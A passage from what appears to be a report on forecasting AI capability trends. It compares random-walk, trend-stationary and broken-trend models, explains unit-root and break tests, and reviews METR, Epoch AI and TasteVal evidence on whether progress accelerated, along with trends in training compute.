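The same equation can date the work-month threshold by converting the horizon to a capability and then extrapolating the capability trend. A horizon of 167 hours corresponds to a capability of 3.74, which is 1.09 units above GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, the gap takes about two years to close, so the crossing date is August 2027. The paper's interval for the slope gives a range of about March 2027 to January 2028, which does not include any error in the conversion between scales.

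The conversion becomes less trustworthy further along the line. The paper converts its October 2028 score of 4.4 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. But its equation gives about 1,900 hours for that score, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock time or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Because the equation is exponential, an error of 0.2 units in the capability score doubles or halves the horizon. The capability forecast also depends on progress continuing from the same causes. A line fitted in September 2024 would have predicted slightly too low a score over the next year, when developers began releasing reasoning models.

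## What a stable trend means and how to test for one

Two forecasters who agree on the slope of a trend can still disagree about the date if they start from different points. For a threshold of one month of work, starting from Claude Opus 4.6 gave a date about a year earlier than Kwa and colleagues' fitted line, because that model landed well above the line. Starting from the model means assuming that its extra progress is permanent, rather than that later models will fall back to the line.

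Statisticians call a series stationary if its average, its spread and the correlations between its earlier and later values stay constant over time. AI records rise, so they aren't stationary. A forecaster needs to know how the measurements vary around their upward trend.

### Three models of a rising series

Let y be a measurement on a scale where past progress was straight, such as the logarithm of the time horizon. Let b be the average gain per step, and let e be a random shock that averages zero. The three models are:

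- **Trend-stationary:** yₜ = a + b × t + eₜ
- **Random walk with drift:** yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + b + eₜ
- **Broken trend:** yₜ = a₁ + b₁ × t + eₜ up to some date, and yₜ = a₂ + b₂ × t + eₜ after it

Substituting the random walk's equation into itself repeatedly gives

yₜ = y₀ + b × t + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ).

This is the straight line again, except that it carries the sum of all past shocks instead of only the latest one.

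Suppose horizons double every six months, and a new training method puts one model a full doubling above the trend. If the series is trend-stationary, later models return to the old line. A series of records can't fall, so the return would look like a pause of about six months. If the series is a random walk, the extra doubling stays, and the forecast date for crossing any later threshold moves six months earlier. If the new method has made the trend steeper, the gap keeps widening.

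Counting doublings from the latest AI model is therefore a random-walk forecast, and solving for the date on a fitted line is a trend-stationary one. The two forecasts also use different methods to estimate the slope, b. In a random walk, the estimate is the average change per step, which depends only on the first and last measurements. The measurements in between help only to estimate the size of the shocks.

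AI measurements probably contain both temporary and lasting shocks. If a test happens to suit one model, the effect disappears with the next model, but the gain from a better training method lasts. Cochrane (1991), in *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, shows that any series with lasting shocks can be split into a pure random walk and a stationary part, and that the random-walk part can be arbitrarily small.

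### How fast the errors grow

A random-walk forecast h steps ahead has two sources of error. The h future shocks add up, which contributes h × σ² to the variance if σ is the typical size of a shock. The slope, estimated from n past steps, is also slightly wrong, and that mistake grows with distance, which contributes h² × σ² ÷ n. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, combine the two:

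typical error = σ × √(h + h² ÷ n).

Suppose the accounting firm had 13 quarterly measurements, and so 12 past steps, with shocks of half a doubling. The table compares the errors, in doublings, of the random walk and of a straight line whose residuals are also half a doubling.

| Quarters ahead | Straight line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.83 |
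| 16 | 0.97 | 3.06 |

One quarter ahead, the random walk is slightly more accurate than the straight line because it starts from the latest measurement. Two years ahead, its error is two and a half times as large as the straight line's. The firm needs four more doublings at six months each, which will take two years, so the random walk's error of 1.83 doublings shifts the crossing date by about 11 months, compared with about four months for the straight line. The choice of model, which the usual regression formula leaves out, can therefore matter more than the uncertainty in the slope.

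The random-walk figure is still somewhat too low, because the firm would have to estimate σ from the same 12 steps. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the squared error by (n − 1) ÷ (n − 3), which raises the figure from 1.83 to about 2.0. With only five past steps, the same correction would raise the figure by about 40%.

### What happened with 53 past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and milk. For each one, they used six years of data to forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated this, which gave 6,391 forecasts in all.

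The errors grew with forecast distance roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about double the prediction, so a typical error was about 1.4 times the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to shocks that tend to be followed by others in the same direction. The same correlation would raise the firm's two-year error from 1.8 doublings to about 2.4, before any correction for estimating σ.

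They also found that forecasts improved with more years of history, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested. We would expect this if each technology's average rate of improvement had stayed the same. Some trends did break, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year, but even with 33 years of data, the forecast gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

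The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks. If the relationship held for something that doubles twice a year, its quarterly shocks would be about 0.8 doublings, more than the firm's assumed 0.5. No technology in the sample improved that fast, so this is only weak evidence that AI forecasts need wide intervals.

These results may not carry over fully to AI, for two reasons. First, the data are mostly costs, which have natural units, while AI scales depend on which tasks someone chooses. Second, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, that hadn't clearly become cheaper over the whole record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which to drop, so the test probably understates the risk that a promising trend stalls.

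### When scores and compute rise together

Lasting shocks can also make unrelated series appear related when a forecaster regresses one rising series on another. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. A standard test at the 5% level should have found a relationship in about 5% of the pairs, but it found one in about three-quarters of them. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, the test found a relationship 96% of the time, and the predictors appeared to explain 59% of the variation on average.

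This is a spurious regression. The usual test treats each observation as independent evidence, but two wandering series can stay above or below their averages together for long stretches by chance. Giles (2015) notes in *Illustrating spurious regressions* that a larger sample makes the problem worse. Granger and Newbold's random walks had no drift, and two series that both climb steadily, as AI scores and training compute do, will fit each other even better whether or not they are connected.

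Residuals that stay positive or negative for long stretches are a warning sign. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which measures this, is near 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and near 0 when each is almost the same as the last. It averaged 0.32 for Granger and Newbold's unrelated pairs.

The simplest remedy is to repeat the regression with changes instead of levels. When Granger and Newbold did this with their single-predictor pairs, false findings fell to 8%. They also cite a regression of British consumption on other spending and the money stock from 1947 to 1962, which appeared to explain 99% of the variation in levels but none of the variation in changes. The equivalent for AI is to check whether unusually large jumps in compute between record-setting models came with unusually large jumps in score. Changes are noisier than levels, so this test can miss a real effect, and Granger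 and Newbold recommend looking at both.

Compute improves AI, but a regression of record scores on compute alone can overstate how much. By the central estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, better algorithms produce about half of each year's gain in capability, but the regression would attribute all of it to compute. If compute then stopped growing, the regression would predict no progress, although about half the usual progress should continue. Comparing large and small models released at about the same time avoids most of this problem, because algorithms have had little time to change.

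### When the regression is sound

A regression between two random walks is sound if the series are cointegrated, meaning that they share the same lasting shocks. Each series wanders, but some combination of them does not:

yₜ = α + β × xₜ + zₜ, where z is stationary.

According to *Income, health, and spurious cointegration* (2024), Granger introduced cointegration in 1981 to describe a genuine relation between two trending variables, the opposite of a spurious regression.

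To test for cointegration, a forecaster fits the regression and examines the residuals. *Detecting Sparse Cointegration* (2025) explains that the residuals stay within a stable range if the series are cointegrated and wander like a random walk if the regression is spurious. Record scores and raw compute would probably fail this test, because better algorithms raise the score achievable with a given amount of compute, so the residuals would drift upwards. The regression also needs a time trend or a measure of algorithmic efficiency.

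Even a sound regression on an input may not improve the forecast much. The closest parallel is the experience curve, which predicts a technology's cost from its cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that such forecasts only slightly outperformed forecasts from time alone, and that the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. Adding compute to a forecast should likewise help little if compute keeps growing at a steady rate. It matters most when that rate changes, which is also when a wrong coefficient causes the largest errors.

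### Tests for a random walk

The standard way to distinguish a random walk from a trend-stationary series is a unit-root test. The Dickey–Fuller version fits

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = α + γ × t + δ × yₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

If δ is zero, nothing pulls the series back to the trend line, and it is a random walk (it has a unit root). If δ is −0.2, a fifth of any gap from the trend line closes at each step. The test assumes a random walk unless the estimate of δ is far enough below zero. It needs its own table of critical values because the usual ones don't apply to random walks.

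With few observations, the test usually misses a slow return to the trend. In simulations with 25 observations and no trend to estimate, it detected the return in 34% of series when a fifth of the gap closed at each step, and in 15% when a tenth did. AI series do have trends, and *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration* (2019) warns that including a trend makes these tests considerably less powerful. But leaving out a trend that the data contain makes the test's error rate wrong.

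Economists have the same difficulty with much longer records. DeJong, Nankervis and colleagues (1992), in *Integration Versus Trend Stationarity in Time Series*, concluded that classical tests had too little power to tell the two models apart, and that it was premature to treat random walks as an established fact about economies. Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1996), in *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, developed more powerful tests, but no test solves the problem entirely. Cochrane shows that some random walks are practically indistinguishable from trend-stationary series in any finite sample, because the random-walk part of a series can be arbitrarily small. The same argument applies to tests for cointegration.

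A forecaster who runs a unit-root test on 15 AI models and fails to reject a random walk has therefore learned very little.

### Tests for a break

A break in the trend makes unit-root tests even harder to interpret. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, proved that the standard tests can't reject a random walk when the true series is stationary around a trend with one break, however much data there is. A change of slope leaves long runs of residuals on one side of a single fitted line, and these runs look like lasting shocks. Perron reanalysed 14 American economic series, allowing for a sudden drop in level at the 1929 crash, and could then reject the random walk for 11.

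The choice between a random walk with drift and a broken trend changes the forecast date. Suppose horizons doubled every eight months for two years and then every four months for two more, making nine doublings in 48 months. A random walk with drift extrapolates the average rate over the whole period, 5.3 months per doubling, so four more doublings would take 21 months. A broken trend extrapolates only the recent rate, four months per doubling, so they would take 16 months.

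Perron chose his break dates from history. Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, estimated the dates from the data instead and found less evidence against random walks. With AI trends, too, someone who sees a bend in a chart, finds a famous model released near it and then tests for a break at that date will overstate the evidence for a break.

For a date that really was fixed in advance, the usual tool is the Chow test. The forecaster fits one line to all N measurements and separate lines before and after the date, then compares the sums of squared residuals, S:

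F = [(S_one line − S_two lines) ÷ 2] ÷ [S_two lines ÷ (N − 4)].

The 2 is the number of extra parameters, and the 4 is the total number of intercepts and slopes in the two lines. A large F means that splitting the data improved the fit more than chance would explain.

If the date is unknown, the forecaster can calculate F at every possible date and take the largest. The largest of many F values is more likely to be high by chance, so the threshold for significance must be higher. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) ran this scan on a benchmark of how well AI designs experiments, leaving at least three models on each side of every candidate date. It set the threshold by repeating the scan on 3,000 artificial series that had no break. One of its two measures had a clear break. For the other, which scores only the final result, the largest F was 7.2. With 17 models and a date fixed in advance,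 that would give a p-value of about 0.008, but allowing for the search raised it to 0.12.

The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this approach to several breaks. Their method finds the break dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals, subject to a minimum number of observations between breaks. It adds another break only if doing so improves the fit enough. Each segment needs its own slope and intercept, and with 15 models, two breaks leave only about five models for estimating each line.

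### Too few records

With only a few years of data, a forecaster can reliably detect only large changes in a trend. Suppose the accounting firm had about four years of quarterly measurements, with shocks of half a doubling, and horizons doubled every six months until the midpoint. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of slope there, the firm would need the doubling time to fall to about 3.6 months if the series were trend-stationary, or to about 2.4 months if it were a random walk. Smaller changes could still move a crossing date by many months.

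Actual AI series are harder to test than this example because the standard tests assume equally spaced observations, and companies don't release record-setting models at regular intervals. Filling the gaps with interpolated daily values turns 15 models into a thousand data points but adds no information. Granger and Newbold similarly point out that in a smooth series, even a real new observation adds little to 20 existing ones because it is so close to the last one.

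Keeping only records also removes evidence of errors. If one model scores too high by luck, the weaker models that would reveal the error never enter the series, and the only sign is a longer wait for the next record. The scale can also produce a break in the trend by itself. Nguyen and Fithian showed that difficulty on METR's tasks hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, so steady progress in ability would look like a sudden acceleration as models passed through that range.

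### Comparing forecasts instead

Farmer and Lafond relied on backtests because they considered most of their series, often only 15 or 20 points long, too short for unit-root tests. A forecaster can also backtest with AI data, adding one AI model at a time and using each candidate curve to predict the next six months. The candidates should include a straight line, a random walk from the latest record and a broken trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this approach to compare eight curves.

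A backtest measures how well each curve predicts, which is what the forecaster cares about. It doesn't require deciding which process generated the data, and Cochrane warns that even deciding correctly wouldn't establish which model works better as an approximation in a small sample.

Successive forecasts in a backtest share most of their data, so twenty forecasts from one series provide much less evidence than twenty independent tests. Three years of data are also too few to test a forecast five years ahead. To account for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated many artificial datasets from their statistical model, ran the same backtest on each, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range. They could also pool 53 technologies, whereas forecasters of AI have only a few scales, many of them based on the same models.

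A forecaster can run the checks in this order:

1. Mark every change of test version or scale, and convert the older results before fitting anything.
2. Fit a straight line and plot the residuals by date. Long runs above or below zero suggest a random walk or a break.
3. Estimate the slope again from the average change per step. If the two slopes give very different dates, report both.
4. If compute is the predictor, repeat the regression with changes and with a time trend added.
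5. Scan for a break, with at least three models on each side, and judge the largest F against simulated series that have none.
6. Backtest the line, the random walk and any broken trend over the same periods, and count how often each one's intervals contained the result.
7. If no curve clearly wins, use the random walk's wider interval.

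## Whether benchmark trends have been stable

AI progress has roughly followed a straight line, but the slope has changed. Most series that go back far enough became steeper during 2024, when companies began to train reasoning models. Two others became steeper in late 2025, and at least one shows no change.

### The speed-up in 2024

Kwa and colleagues warned in 2025 that their seven-month doubling time might be out of date, because growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the estimate with more tasks. The table gives the doubling times from both versions, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

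| Models released since | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the 2019 figure for the revised tasks relies on old results for those three.

Changing the tasks made the trend steeper. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Still, most of the speed-up was already visible on the original tasks, where growth since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as growth since 2019, compared with 2.2 times on the revised tasks.

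Errors in measuring individual models are unlikely to explain a difference this large. METR put its usual error at about a factor of two, or one doubling, in either direction. The models released from early 2024 to late 2025 span seven or eight doublings at the 89-day rate, so an overestimate of one doubling at the end of that period would shorten the estimated doubling time by only about 15%.

The faster rate then held for a while. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* reports that METR's fit to data up to April 2026 gave a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as in January. But this series has a 16-hour ceiling, so it can't show whether progress sped up again later in 2026.

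In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether a single line was still the best way to predict new results. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write code for classification problems. To each measure it fitted eight curves:

- one straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
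- a line with a single bend, if the data justified one
- five smooth curves that steepen over time, from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

Epoch AI backtested each curve by adding one model at a time, usually starting from the first four or five. Before comparing the curves, it chose prediction error over the following six months as the main score. To check whether a ranking depended on a few results, it reranked the curves after leaving out one model at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily series.

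Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One kept only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, and one of these smoothed the steps between records so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

Fitting separate trend lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions for ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A time horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would, at that rate, double every 2 to 3.5 months. On WeirdML, a single trend line for all models gave the best predictions.

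This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about what comes next. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and these fits give similar forecasts for the next six months but very different ones for the next five years. The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster couldn't have drawn it in early 2024, months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September.

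The result does not isolate reasoning as the cause either. Within a few months, companies also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Epoch AI uses "reasoning" as a label for all of these changes together.

### A second speed-up in late 2025

TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark of experiment design, shows the largest change of slope. The model being tested describes an experiment, a separate AI (kept the same throughout) writes and runs the code, and the model reads the results and plans the next experiment. Each attempt allows 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

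Their main score is

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needs to reach the same score.

A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. GPT-4 scored 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, scored 2.3.

The break falls on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. Before then, the multiplier doubled every 14 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54), and since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Fitting two lines instead of one raised the share of variation explained from 82% to 96%. The F statistic was 26.5, and fewer than one in a thousand simulated series without a break produced a value that high.

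It is more certain that a break occurred than when it occurred. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the scan put the break at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and at GPT-5.4 in another 20%. Their interval for the recent doubling time accounts for uncertainty about the date. It would have narrowed to 2.3 to 4.8 months if they had treated the date as known. The early slope is much less certain than the recent one because only six of the 17 models in the fit came out before GPT-5.2.

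The median doubling time for the recent period stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months under every alternative method tested. Even without the two newest models, 82% of samples still had a significant break.

However, the break depends on which TasteVal score is used. The score for the final result alone had no significant break and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. It rose by 13% between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, while the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold. If results improve only slowly late in an attempt, a slightly better model can reach the earlier model's final score many hours sooner. The slower trend is therefore better for forecasting research quality, and the faster one for forecasting savings in chip time.

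The TasteVal multiplier also grew faster relative to general ability, as measured by ECI. It doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. Together with the doubling times, these figures imply that ECI rose by about 13 points a year before GPT-5.2 and 18 afterwards. ECI's growth rate therefore increased by only about 40%, while the multiplier's increased almost fivefold.

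METR's assessment of Anthropic found a larger acceleration in general ability, using non-public evidence. According to Infobae, METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and METR held about 15 interviews with key staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year's progress on benchmarks equalled that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

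Unreleased models contributed to that figure. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR reached 1.9 by adding newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. These internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, although Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

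The crossing date depends heavily on whether a trend jumps once or becomes steeper. If a threshold is four years away at the old rate, a single jump equal to six months of progress shortens the wait to three and a half years, while a doubled slope shortens it to two.

Anyone who adds internal models to a public series also has to date all the models the same way. Companies usually release a model some time after training it, so using release dates for the old models and training dates for the new ones would move the latest points earlier and exaggerate the speed-up.

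METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause and credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up, but it considered that share very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI adds about 0.7 and other causes about 0.2, so progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thought that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. If so, AI's contribution must have grown during 2026, and the initial change of slope isn't by itself evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

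In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, saying that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because making each person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR's main doubts, according to a summary that uncutnews.ch published in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, are that Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers and that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal baseline would have been 25% faster, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, but most of those on the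 project concluded that the speed of progress had roughly doubled. They had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research tends to give diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in compute.

METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion.

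Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which was originally about 100 pages long, and this makes all this difficult to check. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, acknowledged the difficulty but said that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and might help other companies go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say how much they relied on redacted evidence.

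### The case for an S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. Such a curve rises almost exponentially at first, grows fastest at an inflection point and then levels off. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, so by their estimate the slowdown had already begun. They said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they accepted that exponential growth might continue.

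Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the data well, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons. A 20% error is 12 seconds on a one-minute horizon and over half an hour on a three-hour one, so a fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair, and that both curves were tested only on the data used to fit them.

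METR rejects S-curves for its series because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues' forecast had a low maximum. An S-curve of this kind is at half its maximum at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes that August. The horizon at the inflection point should fall between these values, so the maximum should be roughly twice that, or about three to four and a half hours. On the revised tasks, both models have longer horizons, and the same calculation gives four to seven hours.

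New models soon exceeded the implied maximum. METR had already published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the paper's date. At 289 minutes on the original tasks, it was slightly above the maximum, although its interval was wide enough to include much lower values. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which it now estimates at 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview followed in the spring at 16 hours or more. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about five hours, so that result alone might have been compatible with the curve. Together, the Opus 4.6 and Mythos results make a plateau at seven hours unlikely.

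The paper's more interesting argument concerns why growth looked exponential in the first place. Ge and colleagues divide ability into a base model and the reasoning added to it:

time horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning).

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. Reasoning is still rising steeply as the base levels off, so the product keeps growing. In the fit, the base passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its inflection point in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless there were another breakthrough of similar size.

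They prove a simplified version of this for a product of evenly spaced S-curves. The product keeps growing until the last curve passes its inflection point, and then flattens. But the logarithm of an S-curve always rises at a slowing rate, so the logarithm of the product does too. The simplified model can therefore explain why growth continued, but not why it sped up. The fitted model can explain the speedup because the added 1 keeps reasoning from having much effect until it becomes strong.

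Results also count against this second forecast, though the test is less direct. The forecast gave about the same horizons as METR's exponential until July 2026, and only then began to flatten. On Kwa and colleagues' original seven-month exponential, the horizon in July 2026 would have been about four hours, but METR had already measured three times that in February. Both the exponential and the two-part curve were therefore too low before the curve's plateau was due.

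The broader explanation is still possible. Epoch AI also links the 2024 speed-up to reasoning models, and its backtest does not show how long the steeper trend will last. Forecasters who accept Ge and colleagues' explanation should treat the recent slope as temporary unless they have reason to expect another advance of the same kind. AI's growing role in research could be such a reason, if METR is right about Anthropic.

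### Are the breaks real?

Dates chosen after seeing the data are a weak basis for a forecast. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant suggested that the bend in METR's chart could be placed as late as mid-2024 if that better fit what was known about AI training. Participants proposed different causes for the bend, including new forms of reinforcement learning and cleaner training data.

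Epoch AI reduced this risk by scoring curves on later results, and Jaffe and Sherburn by requiring stronger evidence from a search over many dates. METR's 89-day rate has no similar protection, since 2024 is just where the window starts. The evidence that progress sped up at some point is therefore much better than the evidence for any particular starting date or for the 89-day rate.

The scale itself may account for part of the 2024 change. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. This rise covered most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder than shorter ones.

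This can't explain the growth that followed, because difficulty rises almost steadily beyond 30 minutes. The horizon grew twelvefold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.3 months. Given the interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time could be anywhere from two to just over five months, which is still shorter than seven months.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, finds that progress on ECI also became about twice as fast in early 2024, which offers some support for a real change. Lewis doubts that this is independent confirmation. People design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the same measurement problem could make progress appear to speed up on both ECI and METR's time horizons. This is a serious concern because both scales rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

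Trends in data other than benchmarks can also mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, total growth sped up even without either company growing faster than before. The same can happen to a series of record-setting models when a faster-improving company takes the lead, which is a reason to also fit a separate trend for each company.

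The speed-up may also be confined to certain kinds of work. All three of Epoch AI's accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. TasteVal's tasks are quick to score too. A company can also train its models for a particular benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between an hour and a half and three and a half hours. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems, and their descriptions were public, so a company could buy or generate similar training material. Its models would improve at those tasks, but a forecaster would be wrong to assume the same improvement elsewhere.

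Progress on WeirdML did not speed up even though a computer scores it too, so easy checking isn't the whole explanation. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused recent training on work under such limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could have missed a change.

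Jaffe and Sherburn removed models' access to the scoring program on four of their tasks, so that the models had to judge their own progress. The compute multiplier roughly halved for both models they tested, but the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0 was similar, at about ninefold on the altered tasks and eightfold on the ordinary ones. Four tasks and two models are too few to be conclusive, but in this case removing clear feedback lowered performance without slowing its growth. METR also reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons.

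Neither result shows whether the recent acceleration extends to work that companies rarely train for. The accounting firm shouldn't replace its own six-month doubling time with METR's 89 days just because the software series is larger. It would do better to keep testing new models on bookkeeping and use the software rate for an alternative forecast that assumes faster progress.

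## Whether growth in compute has been stable

Benchmark trends last only as long as their drivers do, and training compute is the driver with the longest record. It helps with a forecast only if developers keep adding it at a predictable rate and each increase keeps producing about the same gain in capability. Developers have added compute fairly steadily for over a decade, though they probably can't keep up the present rate for many more years. It is much harder to establish how much a given increase improves capability.

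### Growth since 2010

Epoch AI used data up to May 2024 to estimate how fast training compute had grown for several groups of models. "Notable" models are those that set a record, attract many citations or users, or are historically important.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
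| Ten largest at any time | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020–2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |

A single exponential fitted the growth in training compute for all notable models about as well as anything more complicated. But for the ten largest models, a trend that slowed around 2018 fitted better than a single exponential in all 1,000 resamples of the data. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed because early developers had plenty of unused computing power to expand into, while training runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Compute growth for language models slowed around 2020, once they had caught up with the largest models in other fields.

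The estimated growth rate after 2018 depends on whether two unusual systems are included. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games of Go. Including them lowers the estimate for growth after the break from 4.2× to 3.3× a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to more than threefold.

Epoch AI also checked whether its growth rates could have predicted later models. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of four to five times a year gives 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. But those rates come partly from later data. A forecaster in 2020 would have found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the largest ones, which gives 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes the GPT-4 estimate but spans a factor of nearly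 nine.

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4× to 6×. The estimate is weakest for the period since early 2025, because companies have disclosed little about closed models in that time. The largest known training run is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 5× a year from that point would have produced a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Either growth has slowed or a company has trained such a model without disclosing its compute.

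### Chips and spending as substitutes

A company's total supply of chips is a rough substitute for the missing figures. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its supply therefore roughly quadrupled each year, close to the older trend in training runs. However, the chips also serve customers and run experiments, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that final training runs use only a minority of research compute. A company can therefore increase its largest run faster or slower than its supply of chips.

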